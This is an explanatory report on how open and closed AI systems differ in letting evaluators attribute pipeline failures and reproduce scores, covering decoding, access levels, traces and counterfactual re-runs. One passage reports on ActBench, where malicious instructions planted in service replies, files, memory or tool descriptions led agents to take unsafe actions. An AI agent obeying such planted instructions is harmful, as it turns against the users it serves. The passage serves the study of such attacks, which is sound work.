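# Open versus closed AI systems for attributing failures and reproducing evaluation results

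## What are open and closed AI systems, and what is being attributed or reproduced?

AI systems range from closed to open. The maker of a fully closed system keeps it on its own computers, and outsiders can only send requests and read the answers. With a fully open system, anyone can download the files, along with the data and code used to make them. Most systems fall somewhere between. How open a system is matters for competition, security and law, and it also limits what outsiders can learn by testing it. When a system built of several parts gives a wrong answer, an evaluator wants to know which part failed. Evaluators who publish a test score also want other people to be able to rerun the test and compare the score with those of other models. Finding the failed part and reproducing the score both require inspecting parts of the system, keeping them unchanged and running them again, and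 closed systems allow much less of that.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. This calculation uses learned numbers called weights. The weights and the architecture (which calculations happen, and in what order) together determine what the model computes.

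A separate procedure, called decoding, turns the model's probabilities into text. It picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Suppose the text so far is "The museum opened in", and the model gives 1962 a probability of 0.6, 1926 a probability of 0.3 and 1936 a probability of 0.1. (Real models spread probability over many thousands of tokens.) Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer is always 1962. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten will produce 1926.

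Developers can also change the probabilities before the system draws a token. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the chance of 1962 rises from 0.6 to about 0.78, and the chance of 1926 falls to about 0.20. Another common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability and drops the rest. So identical weights can give different answers because of decoding alone. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that makers of closed systems do not generally state which decoding method they use.

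### The model and the system around it

People usually use a model as part of a larger system. In a 2024 post for Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, Zaharia and colleagues named such systems "compound AI systems". The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) describes them as tackling a task "using multiple interacting components". According to another survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), further training does not make a model a compound system, because it refines the model itself without connecting it to anything else.

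A component is a part that a developer can replace separately, and a pipeline is a system that chains several components. A very small pipeline might contain only a retriever, which searches a collection of documents, and a reader, a language model that answers from what the retriever finds. For example, a user asks when the town museum opened. The retriever passes one document to the reader, which also receives the question and writes "1926", but the right answer is 1962. The user sees the same "1926" whether the retriever fetched a page about another museum, or it fetched the right page and either the reader took the wrong year from it or the decoding step happened to draw the less likely token.

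Commercial products contain many more parts than this. Most chat products put a system prompt, which contains the maker's instructions, before the user's message. They may also include tools, such as web search or a calculator, and a router that chooses which of several models handles a request. The model may write out hidden reasoning before it answers. These parts change results. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schick and colleagues in which a language model did better at arithmetic with a calculator than on its own.

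Filters check what goes into a model or comes out of it. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is generating text. They can block an answer or pause it for several seconds, and they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In some products, a blocked request goes to a second model, whose reply is called a fallback. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a widely used index scored two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Sol, as deployed systems with fallbacks, so the scores listed under each model's name measure the whole system.

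Part of a model's surroundings is the harness, the software that supplies it with prompts, tools, memory and settings. The harness matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools as they go. Anyone who tests an agent is testing "the harness and the model working together", according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic also distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, the separate software that sets the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. A change in either harness can change a score. A trace is the record of one run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls.

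### Five levels of access

Outsiders' access to all this varies by degree. The table lists five levels, each with an example current in December 2026. An application programming interface (API) is the channel through which a program sends requests to a hosted model and receives its answers.

| Level | What an evaluator can see | What an evaluator can fix in place | What an evaluator can change | Example |
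|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The answer, and whatever else the app displays | Little beyond the wording of the question | The question and a few settings | ChatGPT |
| API | The answer, the tool calls, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The model's name, the developer's own prompts and tools | Prompts, tools, harness | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| API with token probabilities | Also the probability of each output token and of a few alternatives | The same, plus some decoding settings | The same, plus some decoding settings | GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off |
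| Open weights | The weights, the internal calculations and the probability of every possible token | The whole model, its decoding and the software that runs it | Any of these, including the weights | Kimi K3 |
| Fully open | Also the training data, the training code and saved copies from partway through training | The training recipe as well | The training itself, given enough computing power | Olmo 3 32B |

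Auditors call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means sending inputs and studying outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access covers everything inside the model. Information about how the maker developed and deployed the system counts as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. Most outside evaluators today have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

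In a chat app, the maker chooses the model, the system prompt and the decoding settings, and can change any of them. For example, OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and its *Changelog* lists four releases or updates under that name between May and August 2026. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two people who type the same question may be testing slightly different systems.

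Developers who use an API write their own system prompt, supply their own tools and keep their own traces. This removes much of what the app adds to the model, though the maker's filters may remain. Developers can often also request a snapshot, which is a dated version of a model. For example, OpenAI lists "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" as well as "gpt-5.5". An undated name can be an alias for another name, as when a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol.

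However, API users do not control everything. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe Claude Fable 5.2, launched on November 9, 2026, as a model whose reasoning is always on. With the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets the temperature can return an error, and the API omits the text of the model's reasoning unless the developer requests a summary.

Token probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of drawing many samples, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains. In the museum example, an evaluator with the probabilities can read off the 0.6 immediately. Without them, the evaluator could ask the question a hundred times and count the answers, but the estimate would still have a standard error of about five percentage points.

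APIs report these probabilities as logarithms, usually called "logprobs", and only for a short list of candidate tokens. OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes the output as the chosen token and a limited number of the most likely alternatives at each position. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that gives the probability of a token the user chooses.

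This middle level seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the more capable GPT-6 Astra, so token probabilities are never available for Astra. Google offered token probabilities and then dropped them within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a new way to examine the Gemini models. J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later asked why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the removal was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

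A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, its tokenizer, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (here meaning weights). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so few people will run it at home.

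Many evaluators instead rent such a model from a hosting company, which brings back some of the uncertainty of closed systems. The host may store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save memory and cost, and this can change the outputs. It could also serve a different model from the one it named to the customer (model substitution).

Fully open models also come with their training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are the saved copies mentioned in the table. Michaelov and colleagues count the OLMo and SmolLM families among the most open in this sense. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks data, weights and training code separately, lists a recent model from each family, Olmo 3 32B (from the institute Ai2) and SmolLM3.

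### What "open" usually leaves out

In product announcements, "open" nearly always refers to the weights. In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires. Mozilla uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it says otherwise.

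The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* recounts that the organization published a separate definition of open source AI in October 2024. It hoped to settle what the term meant, but people still use it inconsistently. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights without the data and code do not give people what they need to study and modify a system. Full release is possible, though. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. When the training data is withheld, outside evaluators cannot check whether it contained the test questions.

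### Attributing, reproducing and comparing

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run. It requires a rule for choosing among the steps, since an early mistake often causes later ones. Under a common rule, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. An evaluator can test a suspicion with a counterfactual re-run, which means restarting the system from a chosen step with one thing changed. In the museum pipeline, the evaluator could give the reader the correct document and check whether the output is "1962".

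An evaluation result is reproduced when someone, usually another team, runs the same test on the same system and gets the same score within a stated error. The wording of the answers need not match. If the first team reports 80% with an error of two points, a second team's score of 79% reproduces the result, but 60% does not.

Comparing models requires a reliable score for each and some assurance that the difference in scores comes from the models and not from their prompts, tools or filters. Some comparisons also require details about the models themselves. For example, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data, so fitting one requires knowing both quantities.

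Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. For example, if a product gives the same wrong answer, "1926", every time, the result is reproducible, but it does not show which part of the product is at fault.

Michaelov and colleagues set out a framework in which closed systems pose three obstacles to attributing failures and reproducing results. The maker can change a system without changing its name, or withdraw it, so a later run may test a different system or be impossible. An outsider who sees only the system's final output cannot tell how much of a success or failure is due to the model and how much to the parts around it. The maker also withholds information that some tests require, such as the probabilities of answers the model did not give.

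## Why does finding an error in a pipeline require seeing its intermediate steps?

A pipeline's final score combines the success rates of all its parts, and very different combinations can produce the same score. This can happen even with only two parts, such as the retriever and reader in the museum example.

### One score, two different faults

Suppose the reader answers correctly only when the retriever has found the right document. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds it, and a the share of those that the reader answers correctly. The pipeline's final accuracy is r × a.

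The table compares a pipeline that has a weak retriever with one that has a weak reader. Both score 54%.

| | Weak retriever | Weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever finds the right document | 60% | 90% |
| Reader answers correctly when it has that document | 90% | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| Retrieval failures per 100 questions | 40 | 10 |
| Reading failures per 100 questions | 6 | 36 |
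| Final accuracy with a perfect retriever | 90% | 60% |
| Final accuracy with a perfect reader | 60% | 90% |

Someone who sees only the 54% score can't tell which component to fix. Perfecting the retriever would add 36 points to the weak-retriever pipeline's score but only 6 points to the other pipeline's.

The equation r × a = 0.54 has two unknowns, and a log can supply one of them. If the pipeline saves the document that the retriever returned for each question, an evaluator can calculate r as the share of those documents that contain the answer. Dividing the final accuracy by r then gives a. Longer chains need more such measurements. A final accuracy of 59% could come from five steps that each succeed 90% of the time, or from four perfect steps and one that succeeds 59% of the time.

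In practice, readers sometimes answer correctly without the right document, from memory or by luck. If they do this on a share g of the questions where retrieval fails, the final accuracy becomes r × a + (1 − r) × g. With g at 30%, the weak-retriever pipeline scores 66% and the weak-reader pipeline scores 57%. Dividing the final accuracy by r no longer gives a, so the evaluator has to use the saved documents to sort the questions by whether retrieval succeeded, then score each group separately.

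"Retrieval" can itself cover several steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) identifies five points where the path from a document collection to an answer can fail. The information may not be in the collection, the search may miss it, the software may put it in the wrong place in the model's input, the retrieved text may contain too little to support an answer, or the model may fail to use it. After reviewing the research on coding agents, Jarmak concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. Jarmak also finds that improving one layer often leaves the end result unchanged, as happens in the table when someone repairs the wrong part.

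### An early case of repair by inspection

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought used this kind of record-keeping to improve a working product, Ought's AI research assistant Elicit, which answers questions about scientific papers. Elicit's pipeline ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, then gave the top one to a language model to answer the question. The team ran the pipeline on questions with known answers. For each failure, they examined every step's inputs and outputs, fixed the step at fault and repeated the process. They also wrote ICE, a tool that records and displays those steps.

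One task was to determine whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The original pipeline classified 71% of 48 trials correctly. All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, and in each case the ranking step had missed the paragraph with the clearest evidence. In ten cases, the selected text contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the text mentioned a placebo, but the language model still misclassified the trial.

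The team then had the model check every paragraph separately and combined the answers, which raised accuracy to 98%. They had also added a more elaborate method that examined each group of participants in a trial, and the traces showed that it contributed almost nothing. (A simple search for words such as "placebo" reached 94%, so this task needed less machinery than the team built for it.)

Another task was to report adherence, meaning how well the participants in each group kept to their treatment. The original pipeline got 53% of 135 answers right. In 51 of its errors, about 80%, it answered that the paper did not mention adherence when the paper did. The selected paragraph lacked the information in all 51 cases, so the reader had answered reasonably from the wrong paragraph.

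The 53% accuracy also overstated how well the pipeline found information. The papers contained information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 groups, and the pipeline missed it for 51 of them. So at least 67 of its roughly 72 correct answers came from groups for which "not mentioned" was true. The retriever almost never found the information, but the pipeline still scored 53% because g in the formula above was so high.

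When Reppert and colleagues gave the reader the correct passages in place of the retriever's, accuracy rose to 77%. The net gain was about 32 answers, fewer than the 51 errors that began in retrieval, because the reader made mistakes of its own. For example, when a paper called adherence good and also gave figures, the reader tended to leave out the figures. A log can show where a run first went wrong, but finding out whether the later steps would have worked with better input requires re-running the pipeline.

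The actual repairs followed the same pattern. A better selection step raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%, but final accuracy rose only from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples, which showed the reader how much detail to include, raised accuracy to 70%.

The better selection step measured the probability the language model assigned to one fixed sentence, which stated that the excerpt did not mention the answer. A paragraph was marked as relevant if this probability was low. OpenAI's API at that time returned the probability of text that the user supplied. The APIs for recent closed models apparently do not, so copying this repair today would probably require an open-weight model.

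Over the whole project, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing a trial's placebo, from 53% to 70% for adherence, and from 38% to 69% for questions about papers on language processing. The samples were small, with 20 placebo descriptions. Nobody tried to repair the same pipeline without traces, so it is unclear how much of the gain the team could have achieved by trial and error.

### Longer runs with many agents

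Elicit's pipeline ran its steps in a fixed order. In a multi-agent system, agents with different roles, such as a planner, a web browser and a programmer, pass messages to one another. The order of the steps varies from run to run. A run can take more than a hundred steps, and an early mistake may show only at the end.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can find the faulty step by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, draws on 184 failed runs of 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single task, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have 5 to 130 steps. The tasks were realistic questions that required searching the web, reading files or running code.

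Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, assuming the later steps would have followed correctly from the corrected one. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours studying the logs to apply this rule. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the investigator:

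- **All at once:** the model reads the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remains.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged over short and long logs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

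| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, while a different method was best at identifying the faulty step, at 14.2%. A model that reads the whole log can see how the agents depended on one another, but it has trouble pinpointing one step in a long text. A model that stops at the first suspicious step doesn't read what happened afterward. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

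The methods did better at describing failures in aggregate. When the researchers added up each method's attributions for all of Magentic-One's failures, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to work on next.

### What the record has to contain

All of these methods worked from logs of what the agents produced. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that such logs leave out the more useful half of the evidence, which is what each agent received. A log of outputs shows that the retriever returned the right page and the reader then wrote "1926". The log would be the same whether the reader misread the full page or the software between them cut off the end of the page, where the correct date was.

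By their analysis, a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, or about 39 of 184, from outputs alone. This figure rests on their judgment of another team's logs. For example, when they restored the missing inputs in one run, most of the ambiguity disappeared.

They then built their own dataset, TraceElephant, from the 220 runs that failed out of 380 runs of three systems. A small program placed between each system and its language model saved every request and response. The traces also include metadata, such as the agents' instructions, the tools they could use and the system's code. This recording works even when the language model is closed, since API users can keep their own traces. However, the model remains a single step that they cannot look inside.

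Chen and colleagues measured the value of the extra information by removing it piece by piece. Their investigator was a GPT-4o agent that could open the record of any step and had the correct answer to the task.

| What the investigator could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

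The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is a relative gain: 0.30 is 76% more than 0.17. In absolute terms the full trace adds 13 percentage points for the step and 12 for the agent. (At one point the paper calls the 76% a drop in accuracy, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.17 is a drop of 43%.)

Inputs and metadata help considerably, but the investigator still got the step wrong in 70% of cases when it could see everything. Its step accuracy was 26% without the correct answer to the task, and rose only to 33% when the method had that answer and could re-run parts of the system. Early errors were much harder to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the investigator found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. But most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occur early, when the planning agent divides up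 the task.

TraceElephant also assigns blame by a different rule. It defines the decisive step as the earliest point after which failure is inevitable, given what later components are supposed to do. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, the blame moves to that component. Suppose the museum pipeline had a checker that compares each retrieved page with the question. The retriever returns a page about another museum, and the checker approves it. Who&When would blame the retriever, because a correct page would have led to a correct answer, but TraceElephant would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker approved the page.

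Both rules are reasonable, and they point to different repairs. Scores on the two datasets are also not directly comparable, because an investigator naming the same step in the same run could be right under one rule and wrong under the other.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent closed models on part of Who&When. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all of it and gave the model the correct answers to the tasks. The table compares some of these results with the 2025 figures for GPT-4o, which was also given the correct answers. "Short" logs come from the 126 generated systems and "long" logs from Magentic-One.

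| Model and method | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 35% | 26% | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompting | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompting | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all at once | 67% | 40% | 62% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA | 71% | 52% | 66% | 33% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long logs imply a test set of only 28 logs, so a single log changes a score by almost four points. Neither study included the strongest models available in December 2026. Zhang and colleagues published their labels in 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

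Even so, changing the model and the method has brought a large improvement. Over all 184 logs, GPT-4o found the right step about 10% of the time when it read the log all at once with the correct answer supplied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it 28% of the time by the same method, and 46% of the time with CoLFA, the method that Luo and colleagues devised.

CoLFA starts from the final answer and works backward. It follows records of one agent handing work to another and looks for distinctive numbers, names and phrases that recur in different steps. The investigating model then receives the connected steps in detail and only a brief overview of the rest. On a set of very long runs, this cut the text to less than half the full log. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, found the exact step with the error in 23.6% of those runs with CoLFA, compared with 19.3% when it received the complete text with the same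 instructions. An investigator can therefore have too much to read, but CoLFA still needs a complete record to select from.

Those long runs come from LongRCA, a dataset of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The 23.6% was the best result Luo and colleagues obtained on it, without supplying correct answers. Even when they accepted any guess within five steps of the labeled one, the score reached only 36%. They did not check their attributions by repairing the step and rerunning the system.

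Other methods from 2026 had similar results. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best combination of methods identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compares. An automated investigator with a full log currently usually names the right agent but misses the exact step about half the time or more.

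Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models fail because they lack the relevant information or because they don't report it. As a language model processes a log, it computes internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran logs through seven small open-weight models and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to pick out the failing step.

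The probes found the failing step far more often than the models did when prompted. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of three prompting methods found it in 14% of the short logs and 7% of the long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. On short logs, this seven-billion-parameter model with a probe did about as well as the much larger closed models did when prompted.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that does not reach their answers. Part of the gap may instead arise because the probes were trained on labeled examples, which the prompted models did not have. A probe could have picked up regularities of the dataset, such as where in a log failures tend to occur. The researchers also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer, which raised Qwen 2.5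 7B's own accuracy to 30% on short logs but only to 11% on long ones.

Experiments like these require access to a model's weights. Zheng and colleagues could only prompt GPT-5.6 and the Claude models, so they could not test whether those models also encode information that does not appear in their outputs.

### Is there always one culprit?

The accuracy figures above assume that each failed run has one correct attribution, but human experts often disagree about what it is. When the TraceElephant annotators first labeled the runs independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They agreed on all the labels only after discussing them. An investigator that disagrees with the final label may therefore have given the same answer as one of the experts did at first.

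*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching for a single cause of each failure is a mistake. Three experts labeled 289 failed runs for the paper, which keeps their disagreements instead of resolving them. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, if the agents begin by writing code, an expert who expects them to search the web first will object, while another expert will find it acceptable.

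These percentages probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so an expert who marked a minor slip that the others didn't may still have agreed with them about the worst error.

In and colleagues argue that models seemed bad at attribution largely because the tests counted only one answer as correct. They had models rank the steps and gave the most credit for ranking first the steps that all three experts had marked. On this scale, where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs, and random ranking scored 0.31.

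This explains part of the poor results but probably not most of them. On the longer runs of Magentic-One, the same model scored only 0.44, against 0.13 for random ranking. The newer models also did much better than GPT-4o on Who&When with the same single labels, so those labels cannot have been the main reason GPT-4o did poorly.

Some failures can't be attributed to a single component under any labeling scheme. Suppose the retriever returns a page that gives two dates, 1926 for the building and 1962 for the museum, and the reader takes the first. Either a more specific page or a more careful reader would have prevented the error. Each component's output was reasonable, and the answer was wrong because of how the two interacted. A complete trace would show what happened, but the choice of which component to blame would still depend on convention or on which is easier to change.

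Which agent someone blames for a failure can also depend on the kind of change they have in mind. *Agents that Matter* (2026) measured the importance of each agent in several systems by separately removing the agent, replacing its model and improving its prompt. It used Shapley values from game theory, which average an agent's effect over different combinations of changes to the other agents. Removing an agent reduced success in 91% of the cases measured, while replacing its model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B usually made little difference.

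The three rankings did not match. In a system that writes computer programs, the coding agent mattered most by far when the researchers removed it or replaced its model, but improving its prompt raised the success rate by only two or three percentage points. Two developers could therefore study the same runs and correctly name different agents if one was looking for the agent the system depends on most and the other for the agent with the most room for improvement.

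Even people who built a system and have all its logs sometimes cannot tell how much each part contributed to its results. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav et al., 2026) describes a pipeline of eight agents that interviews a user about a task and then writes a detailed prompt for a language model. In a trial with four people, all four rated the resulting answers higher than those they had obtained on their own. But each agent works on the previous one's output, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot trace any result that users experienced to a particular agent.

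The logs provide some evidence about three of the eight agents. The Scout, which gathers background knowledge, returned a similar amount of material for each of the four tasks. The Architect, which questions the user, asked an average of 36 questions and needed the most rounds for a request with an impossible budget. The Judge, which grades the pipeline's work, gave the first drafts an average of 4.0 out of 10 and the finished prompts 9.3, so it was not approving everything.

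These records show that the three agents did their jobs, but not whether those jobs were necessary. Sankar and colleagues do not know what the final prompt would have looked like without the Scout, with one judging model instead of four, or with a fixed list of 18 questions in place of the Architect.

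## When must a pipeline be re-run to show which step caused a failure?

A trace can show that a step went wrong. To show that the step caused the failure, an evaluator must know how the run would have ended if that step had gone right and everything else had stayed the same. Sometimes the evaluator can work this out without re-running anything. If only simple code follows the suspect step, such as a function that copies a date into a form, a correct date would have produced a correct form. But if a language model or a live website follows it, nobody can calculate the outcome, so the evaluator has to run the later steps again.

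### What reading a trace leaves open

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who labels failures by reading finished transcripts cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. Their example comes from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs. The designers planted a malicious instruction in most of them. In 84.9% of the runs where the agent took the unsafe action, the instruction came in a reply from a service the agent called. In the rest, it came from local files, memory or tool descriptions.

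Agents may look especially easy to mislead through replies from services only because of how the tasks were built. ActBench's designers put the instruction in such a reply in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the kind of harm, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference in either direction (odds ratio 1.15, 95% interval 0.63 to 2.02).

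Even in a single run, a suspicious-looking input may not have caused the error. Suppose the museum pipeline's retriever returns two pages, one of them about another museum, and the reader gives the wrong date, "1926". The irrelevant page may have caused the mistake, or the reader may have taken the wrong date from the correct page and would have done so without the other one. An evaluator can check which happened by removing the irrelevant page and running the reader again.

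Researchers often define the decisive step by a test of this kind but don't run it. For example, the experts who labeled Who&When applied their rule by studying the logs rather than by correcting a step and continuing the run. AgentLocate, a 2026 method described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, uses the same definition and is explicitly presented as only approximating the test, by having a judge reason about the log.

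### How a counterfactual re-run works

The evaluator first restores the system to its state just before the suspect step. Restoring the conversation text is often not enough. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that text alone cannot bring back hidden state, undo irreversible operations or reverse changes in outside services. If an agent deleted a file at step 12, editing the transcript does not recover the file. The evaluator needs either a saved copy of the whole environment or a way to rebuild it by repeating the recorded actions.

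To test whether a step caused a failure, the evaluator keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes one thing, such as an agent's action or the text it receives, and lets the same system continue to the end. Because the later steps usually involve chance, the evaluator repeats this several times and compares the results with runs restarted from the same point without the change. Restarting the whole task is simpler, but the results are harder to interpret because the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains.

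Canale and Soulis (2026) built a test around this procedure in *ReplayRCA*. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they refunded customers, sent emails and corrected stock records. A program checked the final result, so no model or person had to grade it. The researchers kept 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, on tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. Thirteen language models then each read the failed runs and, for each run, proposed a replacement action for one step.

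To test a proposal, the researchers repeated the recorded actions up to that step and checked that every tool response matched the original byte for byte. They then inserted the replacement and ran the original agent from there five times. As a placebo, they put the agent's own action back at the same step and ran it another five times. A proposal's score is its success rate minus the placebo's.

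The placebo, a restart with the original action, is an important control because some runs succeed without any repair. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps this way, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a control, an evaluator would have credited those successes to the repair. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a gain over the placebo of 51.3 percentage points.

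The table shows three proposals for one 44-step run, in which the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The program had marked the run as failed because a required email was missing or incomplete.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
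| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 42 | Issue a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The original refund at step 42 was apparently correct. Restarting from that step succeeded three times out of five, probably because the agent got another try at the email in the next step. The proposed change to the refund made things worse.

Changing either step 34 or step 43 made the run succeed. A successful re-run therefore shows that changing that step can be enough to fix the run, but not that the step contained the earliest or only mistake. Across the 62 failures, there was often more than one step where a repair worked. Repairs at the step most other models had chosen gained 48 points on average, and repairs at other steps gained 31.

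Five continuations also give only a rough estimate. If a repair raises the true success rate from 20% to 60%, the difference measured from five runs with the repair and five without has a standard error of about 28 points. With 50 runs of each, it falls to about 9. Averages over all 62 failures vary less, but Canale and Soulis still found no significant difference between any two of the 13 models after correcting for the number of comparisons.

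### What a replacement may contain

CausalFlow, a method for finding and repairing faulty steps, gives every step a score based on a similar test. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write K replacements for each step, with K = 3 in their experiments. The causal responsibility score of step i is then:

CRS(i) = 1 if at least one of the K replacements turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.

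This definition puts no limit on what a replacement may contain, so a replacement that solves the task outright can make almost any step before the answer look like the cause of the failure. Suppose the museum retriever finds the right page and the reader misreads it. If someone replaces the retriever's output with the sentence "The museum opened in 1962," the reader copies the date, the run succeeds, and the retriever receives a score of 1 even though it found the right page.

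CausalFlow partly guards against this by choosing the smallest edit among the successful replacements, but it makes that choice after the scoring. The model that writes the repairs also sees the correct answer, though it is told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer from the prompt, the share of successful replacements fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions, and from 65% to 59% on medical web questions. It hardly changed on arithmetic problems and rose from 54% to 61% on programming problems.

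The researchers attribute this to the answer guiding the search for a repair when many repairs are possible. Some replacements may also have passed the answer on to later steps. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and the SealQA figure comes from only 21 runs. Canale and Soulis require the replacement to be a single action and discard any free-text explanation in it before the agent continues, which makes it hard for the diagnosing model to pass the agent an answer or a plan.

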